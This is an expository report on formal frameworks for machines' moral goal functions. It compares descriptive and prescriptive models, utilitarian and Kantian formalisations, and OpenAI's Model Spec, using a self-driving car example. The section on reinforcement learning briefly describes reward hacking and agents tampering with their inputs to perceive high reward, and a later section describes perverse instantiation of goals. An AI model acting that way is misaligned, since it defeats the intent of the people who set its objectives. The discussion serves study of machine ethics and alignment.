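# Descriptive and prescriptive formal frameworks for the moral goal functions of machines

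## Goal functions, and describing versus prescribing values

A moral goal function is a formula that scores a machine's possible actions by how good or bad they are, so that the machine can choose the one with the highest score. Engineers have proposed such functions mostly for automated cars, which have to act in traffic without waiting for a person to decide. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, also discuss them for far more capable systems. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Dennis traces the idea of choosing by a score back through economics and game theory to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. These classical utilitarians held that the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness.

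A prescriptive framework states what an agent ought to do, and so which values are right. A descriptive framework is a way to model the values that people or machines have, and it leaves open whether those values are right. The main descriptive example is augmented utilitarianism, which Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester set out in 2019. Despite its name, they do not present it as a version of utilitarianism.

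### A car that chooses by numbers

Suppose an automated car is driving down a narrow street when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. If the car brakes in its lane, it will probably hit and injure the pedestrian. It can instead cross the solid center line, which traffic law forbids, and run into a parked car on the far side.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where everybody is, how fast they are moving and what is broken. An *act* is something the car can do in that state, and the *outcome* is the state that results. A *transition*, written (s, a, s'), consists of a starting state, an act and its outcome. In one transition, the car starts in its lane with the pedestrian ahead, crosses the line, and ends up against a dented parked car with the pedestrian unhurt.

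A *ranking* orders outcomes from best to worst. Almost anyone would rank "nobody hurt, nothing broken" first, the dented car second and the injured pedestrian last. That ranking isn't enough to decide whether the car should brake, because braking could lead to the best outcome or the worst. Comparing a certain dent with a probable injury requires a measure of how much worse the injury is, which a ranking doesn't provide. A *goal function*, also called a utility function, provides it by giving each option a number, which the agent tries to maximize.

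All the numbers for this car are invented. The undamaged outcome scores 0, the dented car −2 and the injured pedestrian −10, and braking has a 70% chance of causing the injury. *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) breaks the calculation into four steps. The decision maker judges how probable each relevant state of the world is, gives every consequence a number, multiplies the numbers by the probabilities and adds them up to get each act's *expected utility*, and then compares the acts by these totals. Braking comes to 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7. Crossing the line comes to −2 because the dent is certain, so the car crosses.

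The law plays no part in this calculation. If the line had been dashed, which cars may cross, the outcome and the score would have been the same. A function that scores only the outcome has the form U(s'). In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester instead propose the form U_x(s, a, s'), which scores the whole transition as judged by a particular person x, the *evaluator*. The crossing itself can now lower the score. If the evaluator puts the illegal crossing at −3, that option falls to −5 and the car still crosses. If a stricter evaluator puts it at −6, the option falls to −8 and the car brakes. The car brakes whenever the evaluator puts the crossing below −5.

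Functions like this are often weighted sums. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give the simplest version:

U = w₁u₁(A₁) + w₂u₂(A₂) + …

Each A is an attribute of the situation, such as harm to a person, legality or damage to the vehicle. Each u turns the level of that attribute into a score, and each w is a weight for how much it matters. The example's three attributes are injury, lawbreaking and damage to property, with weights of 10, 3 and 2. Each scores −1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

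Aliman and Kester use the term *ethical goal function* for a function of this sort that a society, or a body acting for it, writes down to encode its moral values. They want it kept separate from the machine's problem-solving. Estimating the braking distance is problem-solving, while the 10, the 3 and the 2 belong to the goal function, so a legislature could change them without touching the software that tracks pedestrians. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes this arrangement for traffic, in which legislators agree on a function and enact it, and the car then uses it to work out, for instance, whether it may mount the pavement.

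Dennis adds two qualifications. In some branches of AI, including automated planning, a goal is a state that the machine either reaches or does not, such as "nobody is injured", rather than a quantity to maximise. And a machine that does maximise a score must rely on its own predictions, which are never perfect, so a bad act does not prove that its goal function is bad. If the true chance of injury had been 20%, braking would have had an expected utility of −2, and the car should have stayed in its lane according to the same function it used when it crossed the line.

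### What is, what ought to be, and what helps

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, distinguish descriptive from normative statements. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive because it makes a factual claim about people that a survey could refute. "Lying is unethical" is normative because it guides action, and a survey could not refute it. *Descriptive ethics* is the empirical study of what people judge to be right and how they arrive at those judgements. *Normative ethics* is the study of what people ought to do. *Metaethics* is the study of what moral judgements are, including whether "lying is unethical" can be true at all and what would make it true. Some of this literature uses the term more loosely. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, call their framework meta-ethical because it concerns what morality is, how people apply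 it and why, and much of that is a matter for psychology.

Kim and colleagues point out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that somebody could reasonably defend, and that one learns about the two in different ways. Much of the alignment literature leaves the meaning unspecified. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them never define values and use "preferences" as a substitute.

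Decision theory, the study of how agents choose or should choose, makes a similar distinction but adds a third term. For Bell and colleagues, a *descriptive* model represents how people actually choose, and it is good to the extent that it fits their observed choices. A *normative* model represents how an ideally rational agent would choose, and it is judged by whether that ideal is acceptable. A *prescriptive* model is meant to help real people, with their anxieties and limited ability to calculate, choose better, and it is judged by whether it helps them do so.

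Their example is an experiment on lung cancer treatments, in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having the disease and chose between two therapies. Under treatment A, 10 people in 100 die during the treatment, but 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during the treatment, and 26 are alive after five years. Some subjects saw these figures expressed as deaths and others as survivals. Of those who read about deaths, 61% chose treatment B, compared with 37% of those who read about survival. A descriptive model has to reproduce that gap. Most normative models don't allow for it, because both groups had the same information. Someone advising an actual patient must also decide how to present the figures. One option is to show both versions together. When the experimenters tried this, the answers were much closer to those of the group that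 had read about deaths.

Bell and colleagues conclude that an objection to a normative model need not apply to a descriptive one, or vice versa. Expected utility is a case where people easily confuse the two. Economists use it as a rough description of how people behave, although its main role is as an ideal of rational choice, and consultants use it to help clients who cannot make up their minds. A theorem supports the ideal of rational choice by showing that anyone who compares acts consistently enough must behave as if they assigned probabilities and utilities and calculated expected utility from them. Bell and colleagues nonetheless call it a "Platonic myth" that real people have such numbers in their heads for an analyst to uncover. In their experience, the client and the analyst have to construct them.

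In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find two claims made together in AI research: that human behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising a utility function, and that rational agents, including AI systems, ought to maximise one. They reject the first by citing psychological findings, such as people's sensitivity to framing and their tendency to settle for what is good enough. They reject the second with philosophical arguments that an agent can be rational without maximising a utility function.

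Descriptive models can also apply to machines. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of theoretical work on agents: working out how to build an ideal agent, and understanding the agents people actually encounter. It compares this to the difference between designing a perfect chess program and summarising how an arbitrary program plays.

Bell and colleagues note that other authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably. In this report, "prescriptive" covers any statement of what ought to be, whether it is an ideal of rationality, a moral principle or a piece of advice.

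### Framework, content and use

Even with these terms defined, it can be hard to tell whether a proposal is descriptive or prescriptive. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) list augmented utilitarianism among the "normative frameworks" in the introduction, but call it "a non-normative ethical model" when describing the method. A few weeks later, Gros called it "meta-ethical" in the thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026). Some of this may be loose wording, but "descriptive" and "prescriptive" can also apply to three separate things, and a proposal can be descriptive in one of them and prescriptive in another.

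| | Descriptive if | Prescriptive if | The question for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework**: the variables a function may contain | it admits whatever people's judgements respond to | it admits only what ought to matter | May the solid line count at all? |
| **Content**: the weights | they record what people value | they follow from a view of what things are worth | Why 3 for the line, and not 6? |
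| **Use**: what somebody does with the scores | somebody predicts or explains choices | somebody gives advice or steers a machine | What is the −5 for? |

Classical utilitarianism is prescriptive in its framework. It leaves the solid line out because, on that theory, breaking a rule is not bad in itself. Someone could still fill the framework with descriptive content by asking people how bad they find an injury compared with a dent. A descriptive framework can also hold prescriptive content. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester describe their framework as an empty scaffold with places for the evaluator, the agent, the act and the person affected. The user decides whether to fill it with weights from a survey or from a moral theory, and weights from a moral theory make the content prescriptive even if the scaffold is neutral.

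Use is the easiest of the three to overlook because the formula looks the same however people use it. For example, the car's function, with weights of 10, 3 and 2, gives braking a score of −7 and crossing a score of −5.

A researcher can use it to *predict* how residents of the town will answer a survey question about the case. People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so a common model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The parameter β sets how closely choices follow the scores. At 0, choices are random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With β at 1, the two-point gap gives a probability of about 88% that a resident picks crossing.

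An accident investigator can use the function to *explain* why the car crossed the line. Braking had an expected cost of 7 and crossing had an expected cost of 5. The car would have braked if the line's weight had been above 5.

The town council may want advice on whether to let automated cars cross solid lines in an emergency. The weights support this exception, but only as advice to a council that accepts them. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), Aliman and Kester attach a similar condition to their framework, which is meant to help identify what a society should want an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility.

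Finally, the manufacturer can install the function in the car to steer it. The −5 and the −7 then determine who or what the car hits.

The same formula can fail in different ways depending on its use. The prediction is wrong if most residents say "brake". The explanation is wrong if the car was not running on this function; a simple rule never to hit a person would have produced the same swerve. The advice can be bad because the council, on reflection, does not hold these values. If the formula steers the car, someone could object that the car ought not to have crossed, and predicting survey answers perfectly would not address that objection. Gros and colleagues want to use one function for both prediction and steering. They estimate weights that predict the choices of survey participants, and they intend the result for the decision systems of cars.

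### The dispute

A formal framework for moral goal functions can either state the right values or model the values that people have. *Requisite Variety* argues for modelling. If a machine's goal function is not to violate people's moral intuitions, that function has to be a model of those intuitions, and scientific study is the way to make the model accurate. Modelling is also practical, because nobody has to settle which moral theory is true before the machines go on sale. Against this, Kim and colleagues hold that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. Even an accurate model of what people value would therefore need a separate normative premise to establish that the machine ought to act on it.

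The car example shows that an accurate description of people's values does not establish what the car should do. If a careful survey found that residents count an injury to an outsider as half as bad as an injury to one of their own, an accurate model of their values would have to include that discount. An injury to a pedestrian from out of town would then score −5. Braking would score −3.5 and crossing −5, so the car would brake in its lane and probably hit the pedestrian.

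## Formal theories that tell a machine what it ought to do

A prescriptive framework can give the car's designers grounds to overrule residents who give less weight to injuries to outsiders. Utilitarianism is the best-known candidate and the easiest moral theory to write as a goal function. Under utilitarianism, an injury matters equally no matter who suffers it.

### The utilitarian sum

Utilitarianism is the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being. It combines four claims. According to *consequentialism*, what ultimately matters morally is how good the outcome is. According to *welfarism*, the goodness of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. *Impartiality* means that a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it, and *aggregationism* means that the value of the outcome is the sum of what each individual has. If bᵢ(s') is the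 well-being of individual i in outcome s', then the value of the outcome is

W(s') = b₁(s') + b₂(s') + … + bₙ(s')

All four claims are visible in the formula. W depends only on the outcome s', not on the starting state or the act. It contains only well-being terms, which are unweighted and added together. Anyone who rejects one of the claims has to change the corresponding part. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself add a term for it. Prioritarians give extra weight to the well-being of the worst off. People who deny that any number of mild headaches could outweigh a death can't use a simple sum. Many others object to the *repugnant conclusion*, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can have a higher total than a smaller, happy one.

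On its own, the formula is descriptive. A public health agency could calculate W every year to track how a town is doing without recommending anything. Utilitarianism becomes prescriptive with the added claim that an agent ought to choose the act with the highest W or, since outcomes are uncertain, the highest expected W. In the usual maximising version, every other act is wrong. Scalar utilitarians reject this sharp division between right and wrong acts and hold that an agent has more reason to do an act the more well-being it promotes. The difference matters for blaming people, but a machine that always chooses the highest-ranked act will behave the same way under either version.

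Suppose the injury would reduce the pedestrian's well-being by 10 units and the dent would reduce the parked car owner's by 2. Crossing then has the higher expected total well-being, so the car ought to cross, wherever the pedestrian lives. The solid line matters only if crossing it makes somebody worse off, for example because other drivers stop trusting the markings. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the numbers must now measure how much worse off the harm leaves the person affected, rather than how bad residents find it.

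Utilitarians disagree about what the b terms measure. Classical utilitarians are hedonists, who think well-being consists only of the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Preference utilitarians think it consists in getting what one wants. If the owner of the parked car never notices the dent, a hedonistic utilitarian counts no loss, because the owner's experience is unchanged, while a preference utilitarian counts one because the owner wanted an undamaged car.

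A designer who accepts utilitarianism must still decide what software to install. Most utilitarians separate a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. They accept utilitarianism as the criterion but advise people to follow ordinary rules such as "do not lie", since people who always try to calculate consequences make mistakes or never act. The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car. If a fixed rule to brake would hurt fewer people than relying on the car's poor predictions about injuries, a utilitarian should want the car to follow the rule.

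### Preference utilitarianism in a world of cells

A preference utilitarian needs to know who has preferences and what those preferences are. Economists' formal versions, such as John Harsanyi's, start with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, objects that the physical world contains no such list. Brains obey the same laws as everything around them, so a complete formal theory has to identify the agents and their preferences in the matter itself. The article, first published in *Synthese* in 2015, does this for a simplified world.

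That world is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as black or white. All the cells update together at every time step by a fixed rule. A *structure* is a pattern on a finite group of cells. A *history*, h, is the complete sequence of states the world passes through. An animal and a random smudge would both be structures in this world, and nothing in the grid identifies which one is an agent.

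Oesterheld therefore treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about a structure, namely that somebody who wanted to maximise u chose this structure for the purpose. A utility function here gives a number to a whole history. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, turns the hypothesis into a probability:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

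P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick this structure at this time step. It is high if the structure is unusually good at raising u. P(u) is the prior probability of u, which Oesterheld suggests making higher for functions with shorter descriptions. P(structure) is the sum of P(structure | u)P(u) over all the candidate functions, so the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

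In an example with invented numbers, a small pattern either "wants" the cell beside it to stay black or wants nothing, which a constant utility function represents. The constant function is simpler, so it gets a prior probability of 0.8, and the other hypothesis gets 0.2. The pattern is good at keeping that cell black, so a chooser with that aim would pick it with probability 0.08, while a chooser with no aim, who is indifferent between patterns, would pick it with probability 0.01. The probability that the pattern wants the cell to stay black is then (0.2 × 0.08) / (0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.016 / 0.024, or two-thirds.

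The method also rules out some silly attributions, such as the claim that a cat wants to increase the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of a room just because it does so. Entropy rises around almost every structure, so someone who wanted more of it could have chosen any of countless patterns, and the probability of choosing this particular one is tiny.

The welfare of a structure is the average of all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

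U(structure) = Σᵤ P(u | structure) × u(h)

Suppose the cell stays black for nine steps in one history and three in another, and each step is worth 1. The pattern's welfare is two-thirds of 9, or 6, in the first history and two-thirds of 3, or 2, in the second. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step and takes preference utilitarianism to require maximising this total. The sum covers every structure, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether a beetle counts. It also includes smudges, but a constant utility function is by far the most likely one for them, and a constant makes no difference when comparing two histories.

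The steps up to and including the probabilities are descriptive. A biologist could use the same theorem to infer an unfamiliar insect's goals and then use the result to exterminate it. The theory becomes prescriptive when the preferences are summed and the machine is instructed to maximise the sum. Bayes' theorem does not imply that preferences are what matters, that everyone's preferences count, or that one individual's gain can compensate for another's loss.

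The two parts are hard to keep separate when utility is compared between individuals. The functions u and 2 × u represent the same preferences, so no observation of a structure could favour one over the other, but a structure assigned 2 × u has twice the influence on the total. Oesterheld acknowledges this old problem and sets it aside. Requiring every function to run from 0 to 1, an option the article mentions, would fix the scale, but it would require the moral decision that the gap between the best and worst histories matters equally for everybody.

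The formalisation is also impossible to run, because it sums over all possible structures and utility functions and uses a prior that no computer can calculate. In the real world it would also require complete information about every particle. The infinite sums may not converge. Oesterheld adds that a trivial agent with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and that the incomputability makes this difficult to check. The counting rule alone gives some cause for worry, because it counts the same pattern again at every step for which it persists, and counts a pattern plus a few neighbouring cells as a separate structure. The article does show how much a designer would have to specify before "satisfy everybody's preferences" became a definite instruction.

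### Whether maximising reward is utilitarian

Machines that maximise a number already exist. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine learns by trial and error. After each act it receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it picks an act in each state, so as to raise the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next one, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that this logic commits designers to a moral theory whether or not they hold it, and that a reinforcement learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act separately by the pleasure it produces.

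Roff's argument draws a parallel between a machine that learns from reward and a utilitarian. Both judge a present act by the value of what follows, and both try to maximise that value. Both also need a signal of what is good that is not itself a moral notion, and the learner uses reward where the utilitarian uses pleasure. Roff thinks that separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure does not help, because under pressure the indirect versions of utilitarianism revert to judging each act individually.

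Roff then links current problems in AI safety to old objections to utilitarianism. A machine whose objective covers one aspect of its surroundings may damage the rest, as a utilitarian may violate somebody's rights to increase total utility. A machine may also collect reward without doing its task, which engineers call *reward hacking*. Bentham held that push-pin, a simple children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. On that view, a parent who would rather play push-pin than look after the children has found a similar shortcut. Some theoretical agents go further and tamper with their own inputs so that they perceive high reward. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism on this point with his thought experiment about a machine that gives people pleasant experiences for life.

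Roff argues that "utility" has the same content in mathematics and ethics because of its history. The mathematics of reinforcement learning descends from game theory, game theorists took their notion of utility from economics, and economists took it from Bentham. This is Roff's answer to the objection that the two fields use the same name for different things.

Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism share an ancestor, but that does not show that a reinforcement learner is a utilitarian. The four claims of utilitarianism are a better test. A chess program may receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and neither number measures anyone's well-being. The program sums rewards over its own time steps, whereas utilitarianism sums well-being over individuals, so the program has no individuals to treat impartially. Reward can also depend on the act itself, as in the form R(s, a,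 s'), so the learner need not be a consequentialist in the ordinary sense. A designer could use the same algorithm to train one robot to relieve pain and another to steal watches, and if both count as utilitarians, the word no longer identifies a moral theory.

Roff's example is a woman who chooses whichever option gives her the most pleasure. That makes her an egoist, and getting from her own pleasure to everybody's takes a further step. Roff grants that the two kinds of agent start to diverge here, since the learner has no moral feelings and no society, only a reward signal and an instruction to maximise. But that gap is the whole difference between utilitarianism and maximising in general. The part of Roff's argument that holds up is the warning to designers that choosing a reward is a moral choice when the machine affects people, and that a maximiser will exploit whatever the choice leaves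 out.

Some designs keep the reward and the ethics apart altogether. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, give a machine this problem:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here π is a policy, V(π) is its expected reward from the task, and ρ is a moral principle that each policy either satisfies or violates. For a car merging from two lanes into one, V might reflect how quickly it gets through. A utilitarian ρ might allow only policies that minimise the total expected driving time of all motorists involved. Another ρ draws on John Rawls's proposal that people should choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. It requires that, once the car ignores certain facts about its own situation, its prospects differ by no more than a set tolerance from those of any other driver in the same position. Nashed and colleagues call the largest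 loss of task value that satisfying ρ causes in any state the "price of morality". Such a machine maximises reward, and whether it is utilitarian depends entirely on ρ.

### Principles that rule acts out

*Deontology*, the tradition in ethics that judges acts by duties and rules, holds that some acts are ruled out whatever they would achieve. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim explain why they prefer it to adding up scores. They criticize a program by Michael and Susan Anderson that scores each option on three duties, to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy, and learns from ethicists' verdicts how to trade them off. Suppose a company could raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager, who would go to prison. If one shareholder would benefit, a score of −2 for violating the manager's autonomy is enough to forbid the testimony, but if ten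 thousand would benefit, the score has to be −10,001. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

Their alternative, which they developed further with Thomas Donaldson, starts from the idea that an action differs from a movement because the agent has reasons for it. Every action therefore comes with an *action plan* of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which suits a machine that runs on rules. Reasons are also universal. If I think certain reasons justify my act, then to be consistent I must accept that they justify the same act for anyone they apply to. Kim and colleagues derive from this three tests that every action plan must pass.

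The *generalisation* test is the most distinctive. Let C(a) stand for the reasons that apply to agent a, and A(a) for the act. The plan passes only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The notation comes from modal logic, the logic of what is possible or necessary. The symbol ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. The part beginning with ∀x means that every agent x treats the reasons C as justifying the act A. Under the full formula, a must be able to believe that everybody could adopt the plan while a's own reasons still applied and a still did the act.

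Hooker and Kim apply the test to a lie told because it is convenient. C(a) is "a can conveniently deceive someone by lying", and A(a) is "a lies". If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and the reason for lying would disappear. So a cannot rationally believe that the whole bracket is possible, and the lie is unethical. The plan fails because it depends on other people not following it, not because a world full of liars would be unpleasant.

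Under this approach, surveys can inform moral judgments without determining what is right. Whether an ambulance driver may use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, depends on whether sirens would still clear the road if all ambulance drivers did the same. Researchers could find that out by studying how motorists would react. Kim and colleagues want machine learning to supply such facts and ethical theory to supply the principle that makes them relevant.

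Under the *autonomy* test, an agent must not adopt a plan that it is bound to think incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Not braking fails the test because it is incompatible with practically anything the pedestrian means to do later. Braking may cause a rear-end collision, but it passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that it won't, "even if this is improbable". The driver should therefore brake.

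That is the right answer in most such cases, but the reasoning doesn't account for how probable the harm is. It would also permit braking if a fatal collision behind were 95% likely. For the car on the narrow street, the tests probably rule out neither option. Braking in its lane passes the autonomy test by the same reasoning, because it leaves a 30% chance that the pedestrian is unhurt. Crossing the line to avoid an injury probably passes as well, since a dent need not upset the owner's plans and the manoeuvre would still work if every driver used it in such emergencies.

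The *utility* test decides between the plans that pass the other two tests. The agent must choose one that it can rationally believe creates at least as much total expected utility as any other. With the well-being figures of 10 and 2, the car crosses the line. Local custom can also affect the result, since pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap may be safe where drivers expect it but causes accidents where they don't. A machine that follows this framework therefore still needs a utilitarian sum, but it uses the sum only to compare plans that pass the other two tests, and this restriction protects the manager from the ten thousand shareholders.

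Kim and colleagues do not defend their deontological starting point but refer readers to the philosophical literature, so the article offers no argument to a reader who doubts that reasons are universal in the required sense. Stating the reasons is a more practical difficulty. An ambulance driver late for a meeting with the boss could describe the plan so narrowly that hardly anybody else would act on it, and the plan would pass. Hooker and Kim prevent this by requiring the most general description that is still true to the driver's reasoning, but they rely on people to find that description.

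### Kant in a theorem prover

The generalisation test descends from Immanuel Kant's *Formula of Universal Law*, which permits people to act only on principles that they could at the same time will everybody to act on. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) encoded this formula in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can find many itself. The encoding uses a deontic logic, which has symbols for statements such as "A is obligatory in circumstances B".

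Singh represents a *maxim*, Kant's term for the principle on which somebody acts, as a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. A maxim is effective if acting on it achieves the goal. It is prohibited if it would stop being effective once everybody acted on it. This test follows Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant. On a rival reading, a maxim fails only if the act itself would become impossible. That reading rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would collapse, but it does not rule out killing, which remains possible however many people kill.

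With the formula added as an axiom, Isabelle proved that lying is wrong and joking is permissible, though both involve saying something false. The proof about lying needs one factual assumption, that nobody believes a given falsehood once everyone is uttering it. A lie has a goal that requires somebody to believe it, so universal lying defeats that goal, whereas a joke has no such goal. In the old case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is, Isabelle proved that lying to him is permissible if he is concealing his intentions. Singh had supplied common-sense assumptions about belief for this proof, but according to a comment in the code, the proof does not use them because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The permission may therefore result as much from missing assumptions as from Kant's ethics.

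Singh drew on the philosophical literature and moral intuition to write eight tests of a system's faithfulness to Kant. They include whether obligations ever contradict each other, whether an obligation on one person extends to everyone, and whether the system can prohibit both conventional acts such as promising and natural ones such as killing. The new system passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the deontic logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. Singh checked the system against these tests while building it, so its perfect score was expected. The comparison does show that the axiom adds Kantian properties missing from the basic logic, and that Kroy's version lacks features Kantians care about. The tests provide little evidence of how well the system would judge an unfamiliar case.

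Singh found that applying Kant's formula to malformed maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", makes the logic inconsistent. Singh had to exclude such maxims explicitly, a condition that the philosophical literature had not discussed.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) builds a logic in which an agent's act has to be a cause of its purpose. In one proof, Karli resolves never to help anybody so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone acted on Karli's maxim, nobody would help anybody. But every human being needs help at some point to stay alive. Karli would therefore will a world in which she is dead, yet she has to be alive to will anything. In the logic, this contradiction implies that Karli must help some people at some time. The logic also implies stricter duties, with no such latitude, not to make false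 promises and not to murder, because those acts would no longer achieve their purpose if everyone did them. Kant himself distinguished strict from looser duties in this way.

These proofs are only as reliable as their factual assumptions. The proof about false promises assumes that people believe a promise to repay only if nobody makes false ones, which would mean that a single false promise could end all lending. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

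The way an act is described is a problem here too. Olson notes that if Karli's murder of a rival is entered as "destroying a collection of cells", the system may classify it as permissible. Singh gives a similar example, in which a man resolves to lie for money whenever his name is John Doe. So few people could act on this maxim that its universal adoption would change nothing. Whoever translates a situation into logic has to know which features matter morally, which is a large part of what the theory was supposed to supply. In the car's case, "cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone" and "cross a solid line when it suits me" describe the same turn of the wheel, but only the second would defeat the purpose of having lines if everyone adopted it.

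Other recent work checks machines against principles without deriving them from a moral theory. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes two examples. Priya and Rao combined deontic logic with a logic of time, used the combination to state properties such as fairness and explainability, and tested a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Ghosh and Smith classify a machine's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then analyse its behaviour with model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states. *Formal Raising* also proposes applying such verification throughout an AI system's development. These methods can establish that a system satisfies a stated rule, but not that the rule is right.

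### Prescribing in ordinary language

The prescriptions for the most widely used AI systems are written in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", but the Model Spec is formal in the way a contract is, and contains no function to maximise.

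The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its guidance around five values, summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The foundation is *faithfulness to human intent*, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. *Harm minimisation* means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. *Honesty and transparency* concern what the model knows, does and is unsure about. *Human agency* means leaving people better able to make up their own minds and act on their decisions. *Care* means doing dependable work that takes account of the situation of the people it affects and respects the norms of society and of the relevant profession. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which ones apply.

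Several of these values have counterparts in the formal theories. Taking account of consequences is close to the utilitarian sum, a firm boundary works like the constraint ρ, and respect for agency resembles the autonomy test. Faithfulness to human intent is different because it requires the model to find out what the people it works for want. OpenAI prescribes this value, but much of its content depends on a description of those people's aims.

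OpenAI states values as well as rules because no set of instructions covers everything. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models have to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. This approach avoids the translation problem that limits the Kantian systems, since a language model can process a situation as people describe it. However, nobody can calculate in advance what the model ought to do when two of the values conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document philosophically similar to the old one and objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model, or a reader, what to do in a hard case. By contrast, a goal function with weights of 10 and 2 gives an answer in every case it covers, including the hard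 ones, and anybody who disagrees with the answer can see which number to dispute.

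## Augmented utilitarianism, a framework that leaves the values open

Aliman and Kester propose a framework in which a society can write down its own weights, instead of giving it a set of weights to dispute. They started from a problem of control rather than from a moral theory. Somebody has to supply the function that a utility-maximising machine maximises. A machine that is very good at solving problems and takes its goal literally can fulfil the letter of that goal in a way the people who set it would hate, which is called *perverse instantiation*. In an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people ask a machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.

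In the first paper on the framework, Aliman and Kester trace such failures to two mistakes. The first is stating a goal that poorly measures what people want, such as smiling. The second, which they call the *perspectival fallacy*, is scoring outcomes as a remote observer would, leaving out how the people writing the function feel about the way an outcome comes about. Such a function would give a high score to a secret genocide that left a small, flourishing population, however carefully it measured flourishing.

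Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative because it exists to meet this technical need. Unlike Bentham, they do not claim that people ought to promote happiness or anything else. They leave society to decide what its machines should promote and how to measure it.

The framework changed over the next few years. The first paper presents it as classical utilitarianism with five additions and suggests well-being as a goal. *Requisite Variety*, also from 2019, adds a formula and the psychology behind it. Aliman developed the ideas in a 2020 doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, and *Moral programming*, the 2022 chapter, repeats the thesis's description of the framework as "descriptive, non-normative, and explanatory". "Explanatory" includes warning users about logical inconsistencies in a moral theory they want to install. By then the framework no longer suggested a goal and left the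 values to be filled in.

### Five additions to Bentham

Bentham judged every action by whether it tended to increase or reduce the happiness of those concerned. Aliman and Kester keep this structure but replace "happiness" with a scientific measure of whatever final goal a society adopts. If the goal is well-being, psychologists have several measures. PERMA covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, while subjective well-being combines frequent good feelings, infrequent bad ones and satisfaction with life. A person with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre would score high on positive emotion but presumably low on relationships and achievement, so a machine that maximised PERMA would have less reason to implant one. Psychologists can measure either kind of well-being, but they can't determine by measurement which kind a society should pursue.

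Aliman and Kester also make utility depend on the evaluator's mental state. People judge an event by mentally simulating both how it unfolds and how it ends. Economists have found that people value fair or agreeable procedures apart from their results, and they call this value *procedural utility*. The simulation also draws on the evaluator's culture, life history and physical condition, so two people can score the same event differently even when both understand it.

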